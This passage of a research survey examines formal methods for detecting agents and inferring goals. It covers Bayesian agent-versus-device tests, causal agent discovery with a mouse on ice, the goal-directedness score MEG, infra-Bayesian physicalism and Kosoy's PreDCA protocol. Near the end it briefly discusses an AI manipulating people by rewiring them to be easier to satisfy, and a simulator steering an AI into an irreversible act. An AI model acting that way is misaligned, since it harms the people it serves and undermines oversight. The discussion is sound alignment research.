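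They also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, with a training signal from one word fragment per text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier that read the models' internal activity correctly ranked the three kinds by how sparse their training signal was, even on a different set of problems. This suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal how it was trained. It is weak evidence about goals, because the models trained on a sparser signal were not necessarily pursuing goals any more than the others were.

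### Why the priors matter

The equal starting odds are the least troublesome assumption, since doubling them only doubles the final odds. The weights inside each description are harder to justify. If the designers allow for 200 possible balloons instead of four, and the added ones are in places that don't fit the path, the probability that the ten-move walk above came from an agent drops from 0.97 to about 0.36.

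The result is just as sensitive to the device description. Suppose a ball rolls ten cells straight up and stops at a balloon. By the same formulas, the agent likelihood is 1/44 and the device likelihood is 1/880, so the ball is an agent with probability 0.95. The probability is this high because the device description has to learn from scratch that things keep rolling. An observer who knows little physics will often mistake objects for agents for the same reason. If we move a tenth of the device description's weight to the rule "carry on in the direction you started", the probability falls to about 0.47.

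A simplicity prior can make the weights less arbitrary by giving each description a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits in some programming language. But in a general-purpose language, one can write an interpreter that takes any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, then for every agent description of length ℓ there is a device description of length ℓ + *c* that produces the same behaviour. So *D* is at least 2^(−*c*) × *G*, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^*c* to 1.

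For a long interpreter, this cap is too high to matter. In a language with planning built in, *c* might be only 3 bits, and then no system could be judged an agent with probability above 8/9. Orseau and colleagues say that the bias from a simplicity prior quickly fades as the record gets longer. This holds for predicting what the system will do next, but more data cannot separate two descriptions that make the same predictions.

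They suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes programs that take long to run, including a device program that contains a planner. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so everything may now look like an agent. They therefore propose weighting a goal of ℓ bits by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which cuts the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to one in a trillion. This fix is reasonable, but they offer the doubled exponent only as an example, and a different exponent would give different verdicts.

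McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that behaviour cannot settle whether something is an agent without such choices, at least if an observer may attribute any beliefs and any goal to it. For every deterministic behaviour, there is an imagined environment and a goal for which only that behaviour is optimal. For example, the observer can suppose the system believes that doing anything else would immediately make success impossible. Even a falling stone can be described this way, as an agent which believes that any other path would prevent it from reaching its goal.

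They present this as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. It doesn't apply to the grid experiments, which fix the environment and allow only four goals. A simplicity prior also helps, since a goal that spells out the whole behaviour takes about as long to write down as the behaviour itself. But then the prior is what separates agents from devices. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal, rather than comparing competing descriptions. This requires knowing the dynamics, and it doesn't determine which of many consistent interpretations to prefer.

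Even with a well-chosen prior, the test does not measure how much agency something has. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human, who chooses goals and revises them over decades. The probability from the test usually moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, so a robot vacuum cleaner and its owner could both end up at 0.999 even though the owner has more agency.

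### Giving every structure a utility function

In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) avoids having to judge whether something is an agent. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. To state it precisely, one needs to say who has preferences and what they are. Oesterheld works in a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, where each cell has one of a few states, a fixed rule updates all the cells, and nothing is labelled as an agent.

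A structure *s* is any finite set of cells together with their states at a certain time. The probability that it has the utility function *u* is

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would have put *s* there. It is high if *s* serves *u* well and few other structures do. Increasing entropy, or disorder, is a poor candidate for a stone's goal because nearly anything in the stone's place would increase entropy equally well. *P*(*u*) is lower for complicated utility functions, which guards against those tailored to fit *s*. *P*(*s*) is the sum of *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) over all utility functions.

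The value of a whole history *h* of the universe is then the sum, over all times, all structures and all utility functions, of *P*(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*). Oesterheld includes every structure, and relies on meaningless ones to get "don't care" functions, which have the same value whatever happens. (That value had better be zero, or a universe could score higher just by containing more stones.)

For example, suppose that 1,000 structures could occupy a space, and ten of them would control a heater well. The only possible utility functions are "don't care", with a prior of 0.9, and "keep the room warm", with a prior of 0.1. A chooser who doesn't care picks any structure with equal probability, while one who wants warmth picks one of the ten controllers 90% of the time. The probability of "keep the room warm" is then 0.91 for a thermostat and 0.011 for a stone.

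Oesterheld's formula gives borderline cases such as thermostats partial weight, so nobody has to decide whether they are agents. A test of behaviour may miss a woman who is asleep, but the formula can still detect her because it depends on her structure, and her body and brain are still well suited to her goals.

The small numbers still add up, because in the invented case 82 stones count for as much as one thermostat, and there are a great many stones. Oesterheld raises the worry that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Overlap makes this worse, because Ann, Ann without her left shoe, and Ann together with her chair are all separate structures. Treating a thing's goal as the goal of whoever might have chosen it also makes it harder to tell tools from their users. For example, a mannequin is very good at displaying clothes, so the formula might well assign it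 the goal of displaying them.

No one can calculate the total, because it runs over all possible utility functions and the simplicity prior that Oesterheld suggests is uncomputable. The priors are subjective, and *P*(*s* | *u*) depends on a theory of rational choice, which philosophers disagree about. The sum may also diverge, or its value may depend on the order of the terms. Oesterheld partly addresses this by subtracting one history's series from another's, term by term, and checking whether the result is positive, but some pairs of histories may still have no ranking.

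### Singling out the system first

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", with known inputs and outputs. This assumption matters in the ten-move walk. If the triangle is a hospital trolley and a porter is pushing it, the calculation is unchanged and still gives a probability of 0.97 that the trolley is an agent, even though the goal revealed by the path is the porter's. A search for Markov blankets might find the right boundary, or it might group the porter and the trolley as one system.

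In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no boundary between an agent and its surroundings is simply the correct one. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer must also decide which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, unless some further principle rules that out. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. As with Markov blankets, this objection matters less to an AI's designers than the risk that the perspective will shift when the AI learns a new world model.

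A related difficulty affects any test that compares what happened with what would have happened without an agent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky measures the driver's power to steer outcomes by comparing the result with a baseline, such as a car that turns at random at every junction.

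Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, asks where this baseline comes from. The visitor's actual world model can't supply it. The visitor knows that a competent driver is at the wheel, so in that model the car reaches the airport in good time whichever turns it takes. To get the random car, the visitor has to delete the driver from the model and keep everything else. That requires identifying which part of the model is the driver, which probably takes an agent detector. We can therefore use the comparison to confirm that something is an agent only after we have found it some other way.

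This objection applies only partly to *Agents and Devices*, because its baseline is a rival description of the same system rather than a world without it. The observer still has to choose a boundary for the system to know which outputs belong to it. Oesterheld avoids this choice by trying every possible boundary, which is one reason the sum is intractable.

A commenter on Demski's essay replied that the baseline is sometimes just what we expected. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can conclude from the surprise alone that an agent has been at work. This seems right for surprises, but an AI that has lived with people for months will already predict most of what they do, so they will rarely surprise it. Demski grants that we can often imagine the world without a given agent, but doubts that there is a satisfying mathematical rule for doing so.

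Demski's own proposal uses the observer's real beliefs as the baseline. Alice treats Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice has not, she will copy his bet. An AI could in principle apply this test to each variable in its world model without first deciding which variables are somebody's choices.

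However, as another commenter pointed out, Alice won't copy Bob's chess moves if she plays better than he does. Demski suggests judging from more limited points of view, with less information or less time to think, so that children and animals would also count as agents. An AI more capable than any human would need the same kind of limits to recognize people as agents, and its designers would have to decide how strict to make them.

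## Testing for agency by changing consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that an observer should therefore also ask what a system would do in other circumstances, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock might seem good at stopping water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

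The agents-and-devices test looks only at what a system did, so it can mistake a rock for an agent if the rock's path happens to look goal-directed. The test also works poorly when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description of that choice is much shorter than the choice itself. But even a system that makes only one choice can choose differently when the consequences of that choice change.

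### Causal graphs and a mouse on ice

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. An intervention sets a variable's value, overriding its usual causes. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the graph has no arrow from the needle to the weather, even though the two are correlated in recorded data.

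In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*.

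Each variable also has a mechanism variable, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of *U* is the cheese probability *q*, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left changes *X* in one round and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. The test relies instead on interventions that change a mechanism. For example, making the ice more slippery in every round changes the mechanism of *X*, and the mouse can learn about that from experience.

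If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The discovery algorithm starts without knowing which variable is a decision or what the mouse wants:

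1. **Draw the arrows.** The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and sees whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both *p* and *q*, so both mechanisms get an arrow to it.
2. **Find out what matters for its own sake.** The experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese, so that where the mouse ends up makes no difference. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. Nothing lies downstream of *U*, so there is no such link to cut, and the arrow from the cheese's mechanism survives.
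3. **Check that the response has a purpose.** The experimenter cuts the link from the mouse's choice to its position. The mouse stops adapting to the cheese too, because its choice no longer achieves anything. An arrow that survives step 2 and disappears here is called terminal.
4. **Read off the agent.** A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility. Here those are *D* and *U*. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

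### What the guarantee depends on

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. They assume that agents always respond optimally to a changed mechanism and that they break ties in a fixed order. They also assume that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, that only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows, and that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent.

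The last assumption fails when a care robot and a person share the same utility because the robot is trying to get the person what she wants. The algorithm then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects only another agent's utility, even if the other agent's response then affects the first.

The proof also assumes that someone has already chosen the variables and worked out how to measure and set each one and its mechanism. The algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility if the list of variables omits the cheese, and as a decision if the list omits the mouse's choice. So in an unlabelled world model, something else must separate the variables before the test can start.

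Under this test, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on how much of its history is included. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a trained AI policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

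People pass the test easily, since you can usually tell them what has changed. A sleeping person should pass in principle, because the test allows her time to find out about the change, but a robot that watches her for a minute won't see her adapt.

### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that nothing in this definition determines which variables are mechanisms. One can draw the cheese's location as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The causal structure is the same either way, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the first drawing. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs no mechanism variables and gives a score instead of a yes or no.

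To score a policy π for a utility function, one first lists every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, one takes the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual decisions than blind guessing does:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π\*(*D* | what the agent observes) − ln(1/*n*) ) ],

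where π\* ranges over those most-random policies, *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over decisions and the average is over what π actually does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

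A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. The score is an average log likelihood ratio, so the evidence adds up over decisions. After 20 choices by the 80% mouse, the evidence would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about 47 to 1.

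If the goal is unknown, an observer can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier variable, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long plan before it ends.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in one corner and tries to reach another without being blown off a cliff by the wind.

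| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| One move in ten random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Half of moves random | 0.20 | 2.9 |

Enlarging the goal mostly lowered the score for the actual reward, because more policies could then succeed by accident. The search kept finding high scores because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behavior better than its actual goal did. The search can also miss the best answer, as in the first row, where its result scored lower than the actual reward.

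In the fifth row, making one move in ten random cut the score for the actual reward to 2.4, probably because a stray step near a cliff loses so much reward that the agent's average looks like that of a much more random policy. This is discouraging for detecting people, who make mistakes at least that often, though few of their mistakes are as harmful.

### Intervening in a model instead of the world

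Both methods require experiments. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm changes mechanisms, and computing MEG requires trying other policies in the same environment. A household robot can't keep rearranging Ann's kitchen to see whether she adapts, and it can't make her act at random. It could run the experiments inside its world model, but the results would only be more predictions. If the model has learned only that Ann goes to the left-hand cupboard every morning, it may predict that she will still go there after her mug is moved to the right-hand one. Ann would then be wrongly classified as a device because of a flaw in the model.

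Even making the change is difficult, because one number in the latent state can encode more than one object. If a number encodes the combined position of a woman and her dog, changing it moves both. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) treats an intervention as adding a fixed amount to one property of one object in the latent state, and tests whether the effects are limited to what that property influences.

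Whether to trust the answer depends on the question. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds, using a boat that a hidden current pushes off course:

- **Prediction:** Where will the boat probably go, given how its pilot usually steers?
- **Intervention:** Where would it go, on average over possible currents, if we set a different heading?
- **Individual counterfactual:** Where would it have gone on this occasion, in this same current, with a different heading?

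A model trained on recordings can answer the intervention question correctly if nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, and if the recordings include that action in the relevant situations. Hospital recordings could easily violate the first condition. If nurses give more help to frailer patients and the recordings don't show frailty, the model may predict that help makes patients worse.

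No amount of such data can show what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Suppose the outcome under one action is a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome under another is either the same number or 1 minus that number. Both versions produce identical data, but if the first action gives 0.9, the second would have given 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes taking the observed outcome and adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. On four simulators, this raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, but fails for collisions or for a worn motor that delivers only part of each command. It may often fail for people too, since the effect of offering help can depend heavily on a person's unobserved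 mood. Where such assumptions can't be checked, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that a model output bounds or uncertainty instead of one confident answer.

The agent test compares how a decision rule behaves on average under different mechanisms, so it requires predicting the effects of interventions but not individual counterfactuals. These predictions are hard because the interventions change the rules by which the world works. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* that learned simulators tend to keep applying the law from their training data even when those rules change. More data from the same range doesn't help, since many possible laws make the same predictions inside that range but different ones outside it.

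Their solution is to specify in advance how a parameter such as gravity enters the equations, for instance as a multiplier θ in θ*g*(*z*) + *h*(*z*). The model learns *g* and *h* from data and can then handle new values of θ. When they changed parameters without supplying such a formula, errors were between seven and a billion times larger than on familiar cases. Nobody has a comparable formula for how moving a mug changes a person's decision rule.

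*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) builds a rougher structure into its model. Preferences determine what kind of place an agent wants to visit, beliefs about which places are closed narrow down the goal, and the goal determines the route. One can change a belief, keep the preferences fixed and predict the new route. This is close to what the agent test needs, but the designers assume from the start that whatever follows the route is an agent.

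### Mice that cannot win, and mice that are mistaken

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes.

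MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a policy's score is zero for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with a stone that "craves" cheese, but think the black hole case depends on how one sets up the model, because the mouse's choices still lead to different states. The proof covers that case too, because it requires only that all policies earn the same expected utility. When they do, the single most random policy is blind guessing, so the score is zero.

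Their more convincing point is that this zero applies to every mouse in the grid, including one that badly wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for goals need not mean a lack of goals. The distinction is crucial for detecting people, because someone trapped under a fallen wardrobe can affect very little and will score close to zero for the goal of getting free.

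Measuring influence alone is no substitute for changing the consequences. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures "agency gain", which is how much better a network predicts what happens next when it knows its own action. The black-hole mouse could have a lot of this kind of influence over where it is standing and still have nothing to gain from it.

Another objection is that behavior may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In CliffWorld, a narrower goal fitted the agent better than its real one. Swapping the cheese for other food would separate these goals only if they lead to different choices in the new experiment. This ambiguity is a bigger obstacle to helping people than to recognizing them. A robot can tell that Ann is an agent without knowing whether she is going to the kitchen for tea or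 for company.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, which creates a loop that MacDermott and colleagues' graphs don't allow. Kenton and colleagues' framework does allow loops between decision rules, so the loop isn't a problem for the causal definition itself. But working out how agents will respond to one another still takes exponentially longer as the agents' options increase.

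An agent can also fail because it is wrong about the world, like the pizza drone with a mislabelled map in *Math for AI safety*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for such mistakes in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating a grid. It used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map from its activity. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the model's failures came from false beliefs.

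The evidence is suggestive at best. Some of those matches would occur by chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did (87% against 83%). Altering the activity in a single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so the map the probes found may not guide them. In a version with a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, which an observer could easily take for a second goal.

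Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' raw weights failed to identify which task each had learned. But this was a hard test, because two networks can behave identically with very different weights. It is easier to probe a network's activity while it is working. In the grid study, one such probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

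### Agent according to whom?

Abel and colleagues generalize the worry about choosing variables. They call an observer's choices of boundary, causes, goals and kinds of adaptation a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency depends on that frame. On causes, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the variables in the graph determine what the algorithm finds. On goals, they note that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. On adaptation, they argue that a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if only the output has to change, but not if the rule itself has to change. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

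Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, close one of these gaps. They agree that every variable counts as an agent with a constant utility, so they call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, a condition the pipe-blocking rock fails.

They also show that the choice of frame is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a coarse description is valid only if interventions in it give the same results as the corresponding interventions in the detailed one. They tested this on a simulation of five countries, whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, the countries behaved much like agents, and the predictions had 89% less error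 than assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the countries did not behave much like agents, and the predictions had 9% more error than that assumption.

They also prove that if none of a system's parts adapts its rule to anything, and a coarse description of the system keeps all the information about what influences the whole, then the whole is not a non-trivial agent. For example, describing a heap of stones as one object doesn't make it an agent.

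More than one description can still be valid. A family, for example, may count as one agent at one level of detail and as four at another. A robot that kept only the coarser description might serve the household's apparent wishes while overlooking those of its youngest member. To guard against this, its designers could run the test at several levels of detail, repeat it whenever the robot learns a new world model, and treat anyone who counts as an agent in even one valid description as a candidate person.

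## Finding running programs and the AI's makers

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, two alignment researchers, treat a person as a program rather than a physical object. The program is a rule that turns everything she has seen and done so far into what she does next. The tests described so far all depend on the variables used to describe the world, and an AI may replace its variables when it learns a better model. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis can describe the physical world in any terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and the AI then works out which programs such a universe would run. If the AI switches from atoms to quantum fields, it can still check whether the universe runs Ann's program.

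The theory grew out of a related problem, which Kosoy explained to Filan in the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Most AI designs judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the AI's own camera feed, so the hypothesis needs the laws of physics plus "bridge rules" for turning particles into pixels. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. "When every pixel goes black, a constant of nature changes" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, so the AI has to take it seriously, even though it is an absurdly contrived claim about the universe. Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses instead describe the universe from the outside, and the AI looks for itself in them. If a universe runs the AI's program with a red room as its input, the AI should expect to see a red room. It can look for people's programs in the same way.

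### A universe with two programs

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian gives every possibility a probability, but under Knightian uncertainty one has no probability to give. An infra-Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

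Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 every day and has good hypotheses about the even days but none about the odd ones. If it treats the odd days as fair coin flips when two-thirds of them are 0, it may never settle on the right hypothesis for the even days. An agent that allows for any pattern on the odd days avoids this problem.

Now take a universe with one physical fact, whether a kettle is on, and two programs. Ann's program outputs 1 if she would switch the kettle on and 0 if she wouldn't. Bob's program does the same for Bob, who doesn't live in this universe. The hypothesis leaves both outputs open, with Knightian uncertainty, but it links the kettle to Ann:

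| Ann's output | Bob's output | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | On |

A universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change how the universe looks. Changing the output of Ann's program changes the kettle, so this universe runs it. There is no sign that the universe also runs Bob's program, since changing that program's output changes nothing.

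The bridge transform makes this idea precise. To each possible state of affairs it attaches a set α of output pairs, the ones that the physical facts leave open. A set must meet two conditions:

1. α contains the true pair of outputs.
2. Take any rule for replacing the true pair with another, apply it, and drop the cases where the new pair is not in α. What remains must be something the original hypothesis allows.

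Suppose the kettle is on and the true pair is (1, 0), with Ann's output first. The set {(1, 0), (1, 1)} passes, because the kettle could be on with either pair. The set {(1, 0), (0, 0)} fails, because it includes (0, 0), and the hypothesis rules out a kettle that is on when Ann's output is 0. Both pairs in the passing set have a 1 for Ann but they have different values for Bob, so we can infer Ann's output from the kettle but not Bob's.

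The transform also handles noise. Suppose a faulty kettle is on 90% of the time when Ann's output is 1 and 20% of the time when it is 0. We can split this behaviour into 30% that does not depend on Ann's output (20% on, 10% off) and 70% that matches it exactly. The universe then runs her program with a probability of at least 70%. In general, this lower bound is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

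Sometimes there is no yes-or-no answer. Suppose a landing light comes on exactly when the two outputs match, as with a pair of two-way switches. If the light is on, the outputs could be (0, 0) or (1, 1), so we can't tell what either one is.

This wouldn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the hypothesis gave Bob's output a 50% chance of being 1, swapping in a 1 every time would raise that to 100%, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. Bob's program and every other program would therefore count as running.

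An AI that finds people by looking for the programs they run won't mistake a mannequin for a person, because a mannequin doesn't run a person's program. But it will count a simulation of Ann as Ann, and the number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy argues that this number isn't even well defined. It is unclear how many copies of a program are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, even if two servers in separate rooms might seem to hold two. The theory thus implies that a good enough simulation of a person is a person, a question many designers would prefer to leave open.

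It treats diamonds the same way. The designers of a diamond-making AI would choose a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond", and have the AI try to make the universe run that physics with a lot of diamond in it. Simulating diamonds on a computer would satisfy this goal as well as mining them. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values might similarly refer to a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, but nobody has written that theory down.

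### Measuring intelligence in bits

A pocket calculator runs programs too, so the AI needs a way to tell which programs are agents. Kosoy scores a program's intelligence relative to a utility function:

*g* = −log₂ *P*(a random policy does at least as well).

Suppose Ann answers ten yes-or-no quiz questions and wants as many right as possible. If she gets them all right, only one in 1,024 random answer sheets does as well, so she scores 10 bits. If she gets nine right, 11 in 1,024 do at least as well, so she scores 6.5 bits. If she gets five right, she scores 0.7 bits. If she gets them all wrong, she scores 0 bits for this goal, but she would score 10 bits for the goal of getting as many wrong as possible.

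Whatever she wrote, she would also score 10 bits for the goal of filling in the answer sheet exactly as she did. To guard against such contrived goals, one subtracts a penalty for complexity, as in the agents-and-devices test. Here the penalty is *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function *U*.

The correction can fail if "a random policy" means flipping a coin for each choice. Suppose a woman makes a million yes-or-no choices, and a 10,000-bit program reproduces all of them. The goal "do exactly what that program does" scores 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 bits. Suppose her real goal takes 100 bits to describe, and she makes the best choice for it 90% of the time. That goal scores about 531,000 bits. It is better to draw the random policies by picking random programs, with short ones more likely. Her exact behaviour then has a chance of about 1 in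 2^10,000, so the score for copying the program drops to roughly zero. Her real goal can score higher if few short programs pursue it as well as she does.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, builds these ideas into a general score for agency called ADAM. Computing it involves searching for the goal and prior beliefs that best explain a system's behaviour, rewarding success at the goal and penalizing complexity. For any behaviour that a computer can produce, the score is at most about the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thermostat's rule takes only a few bits to describe, so its agency is a few bits at most. Random behaviour takes many bits, but Kosoy conjectures that it also scores low.

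Applying ADAM to the programs found by the bridge transform would give an agent detector. In principle, no one would have to decide beforehand whether a person's inputs are the light on her retinas or the signals at the surface of her brain. The detector would still require a rule for choosing among equivalent programs, and Kosoy suggests preferring the one with the shortest description.

### The AI's precursors

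An AI that could list every agent in its universe would still have to decide which ones to help. Kosoy's protocol PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", uses the AI's origins to do this. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the universe would never have run the AI's program. Ann, who typed the launch command, is a precursor. So are a cleaner who could have unplugged the server and a dog that could have chewed through the power cable.

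The protocol has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI detects its precursors.
2. It classifies them as benign (humans), irrelevant (such as animals and earlier AIs) or malign.
3. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
4. Under each remaining hypothesis, it infers the utility functions of the human precursors and combines them. To settle on one policy, it can either add up the results from different hypotheses on a common scale or let the hypotheses vote, weighted by their prior probability.

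The third step guards against manipulation by a simulator. The AI may suspect that a powerful agent in another universe is simulating it. That agent could keep the simulation accurate for years, then alter it at a critical moment so that the AI does something irreversible in the agent's favour. An AI that believes this might act on it even if no such agent exists. Under this hypothesis, the simulator is a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation. The AI can discard the hypothesis if it can tell that the simulator isn't a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

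The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that Ann will launch the AI. "Ann doesn't launch it" then contradicts the hypothesis, leaving no universe in which to check whether the AI exists, so the protocol would miss the most obvious precursor. Kosoy proposes also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ann's choice open and need only a slightly longer description.

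PreDCA deals better with an AI that alters people. An AI that has to satisfy people might find it easiest to make them easier to satisfy, but under PreDCA it would gain nothing by this. The AI looks for precursors without assuming any particular behaviour of its own, so it cannot detect agents whose existence depends on what it does. If it rewires Ann to love paperwork, it still works for Ann as she was before, and any contented people it creates do not count as precursors. The same rule excludes children born after the AI starts up, who would matter only as far as the precursors care about them.

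### Picking out the user

Nearly anyone who lived before the AI could in principle have prevented it, so Kosoy thinks the precursors could include every human who ever lived, and maybe some hominids. To find the user among them, Kosoy adds a rule that picks the nearest precursor, meaning the one who completes a loop of influence with the AI soonest. One agent influences another if the first agent's actions, when chosen at random, have mutual information with the second agent's later observations.

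Suppose the AI starts up at 9:00 and prints a question. Ann reads it and types a reply at 9:01. Bob hears about it and emails a suggestion at 2:00. Ann completes the loop first, so she is the user. But a dog under the desk might bark at the flickering screen a few seconds after 9:00, and the AI's microphone would pick that up before Ann replied.

Kosoy refines this by fixing a time by which only the user should have completed the loop, and then choosing the agent with the strongest link. This favours Ann, who reads every word on the screen, over the dog, which sees only a flicker. The rule probably doesn't remove the need to look for malign precursors, because someone could design a simulation in which the malign agent is the nearest one.

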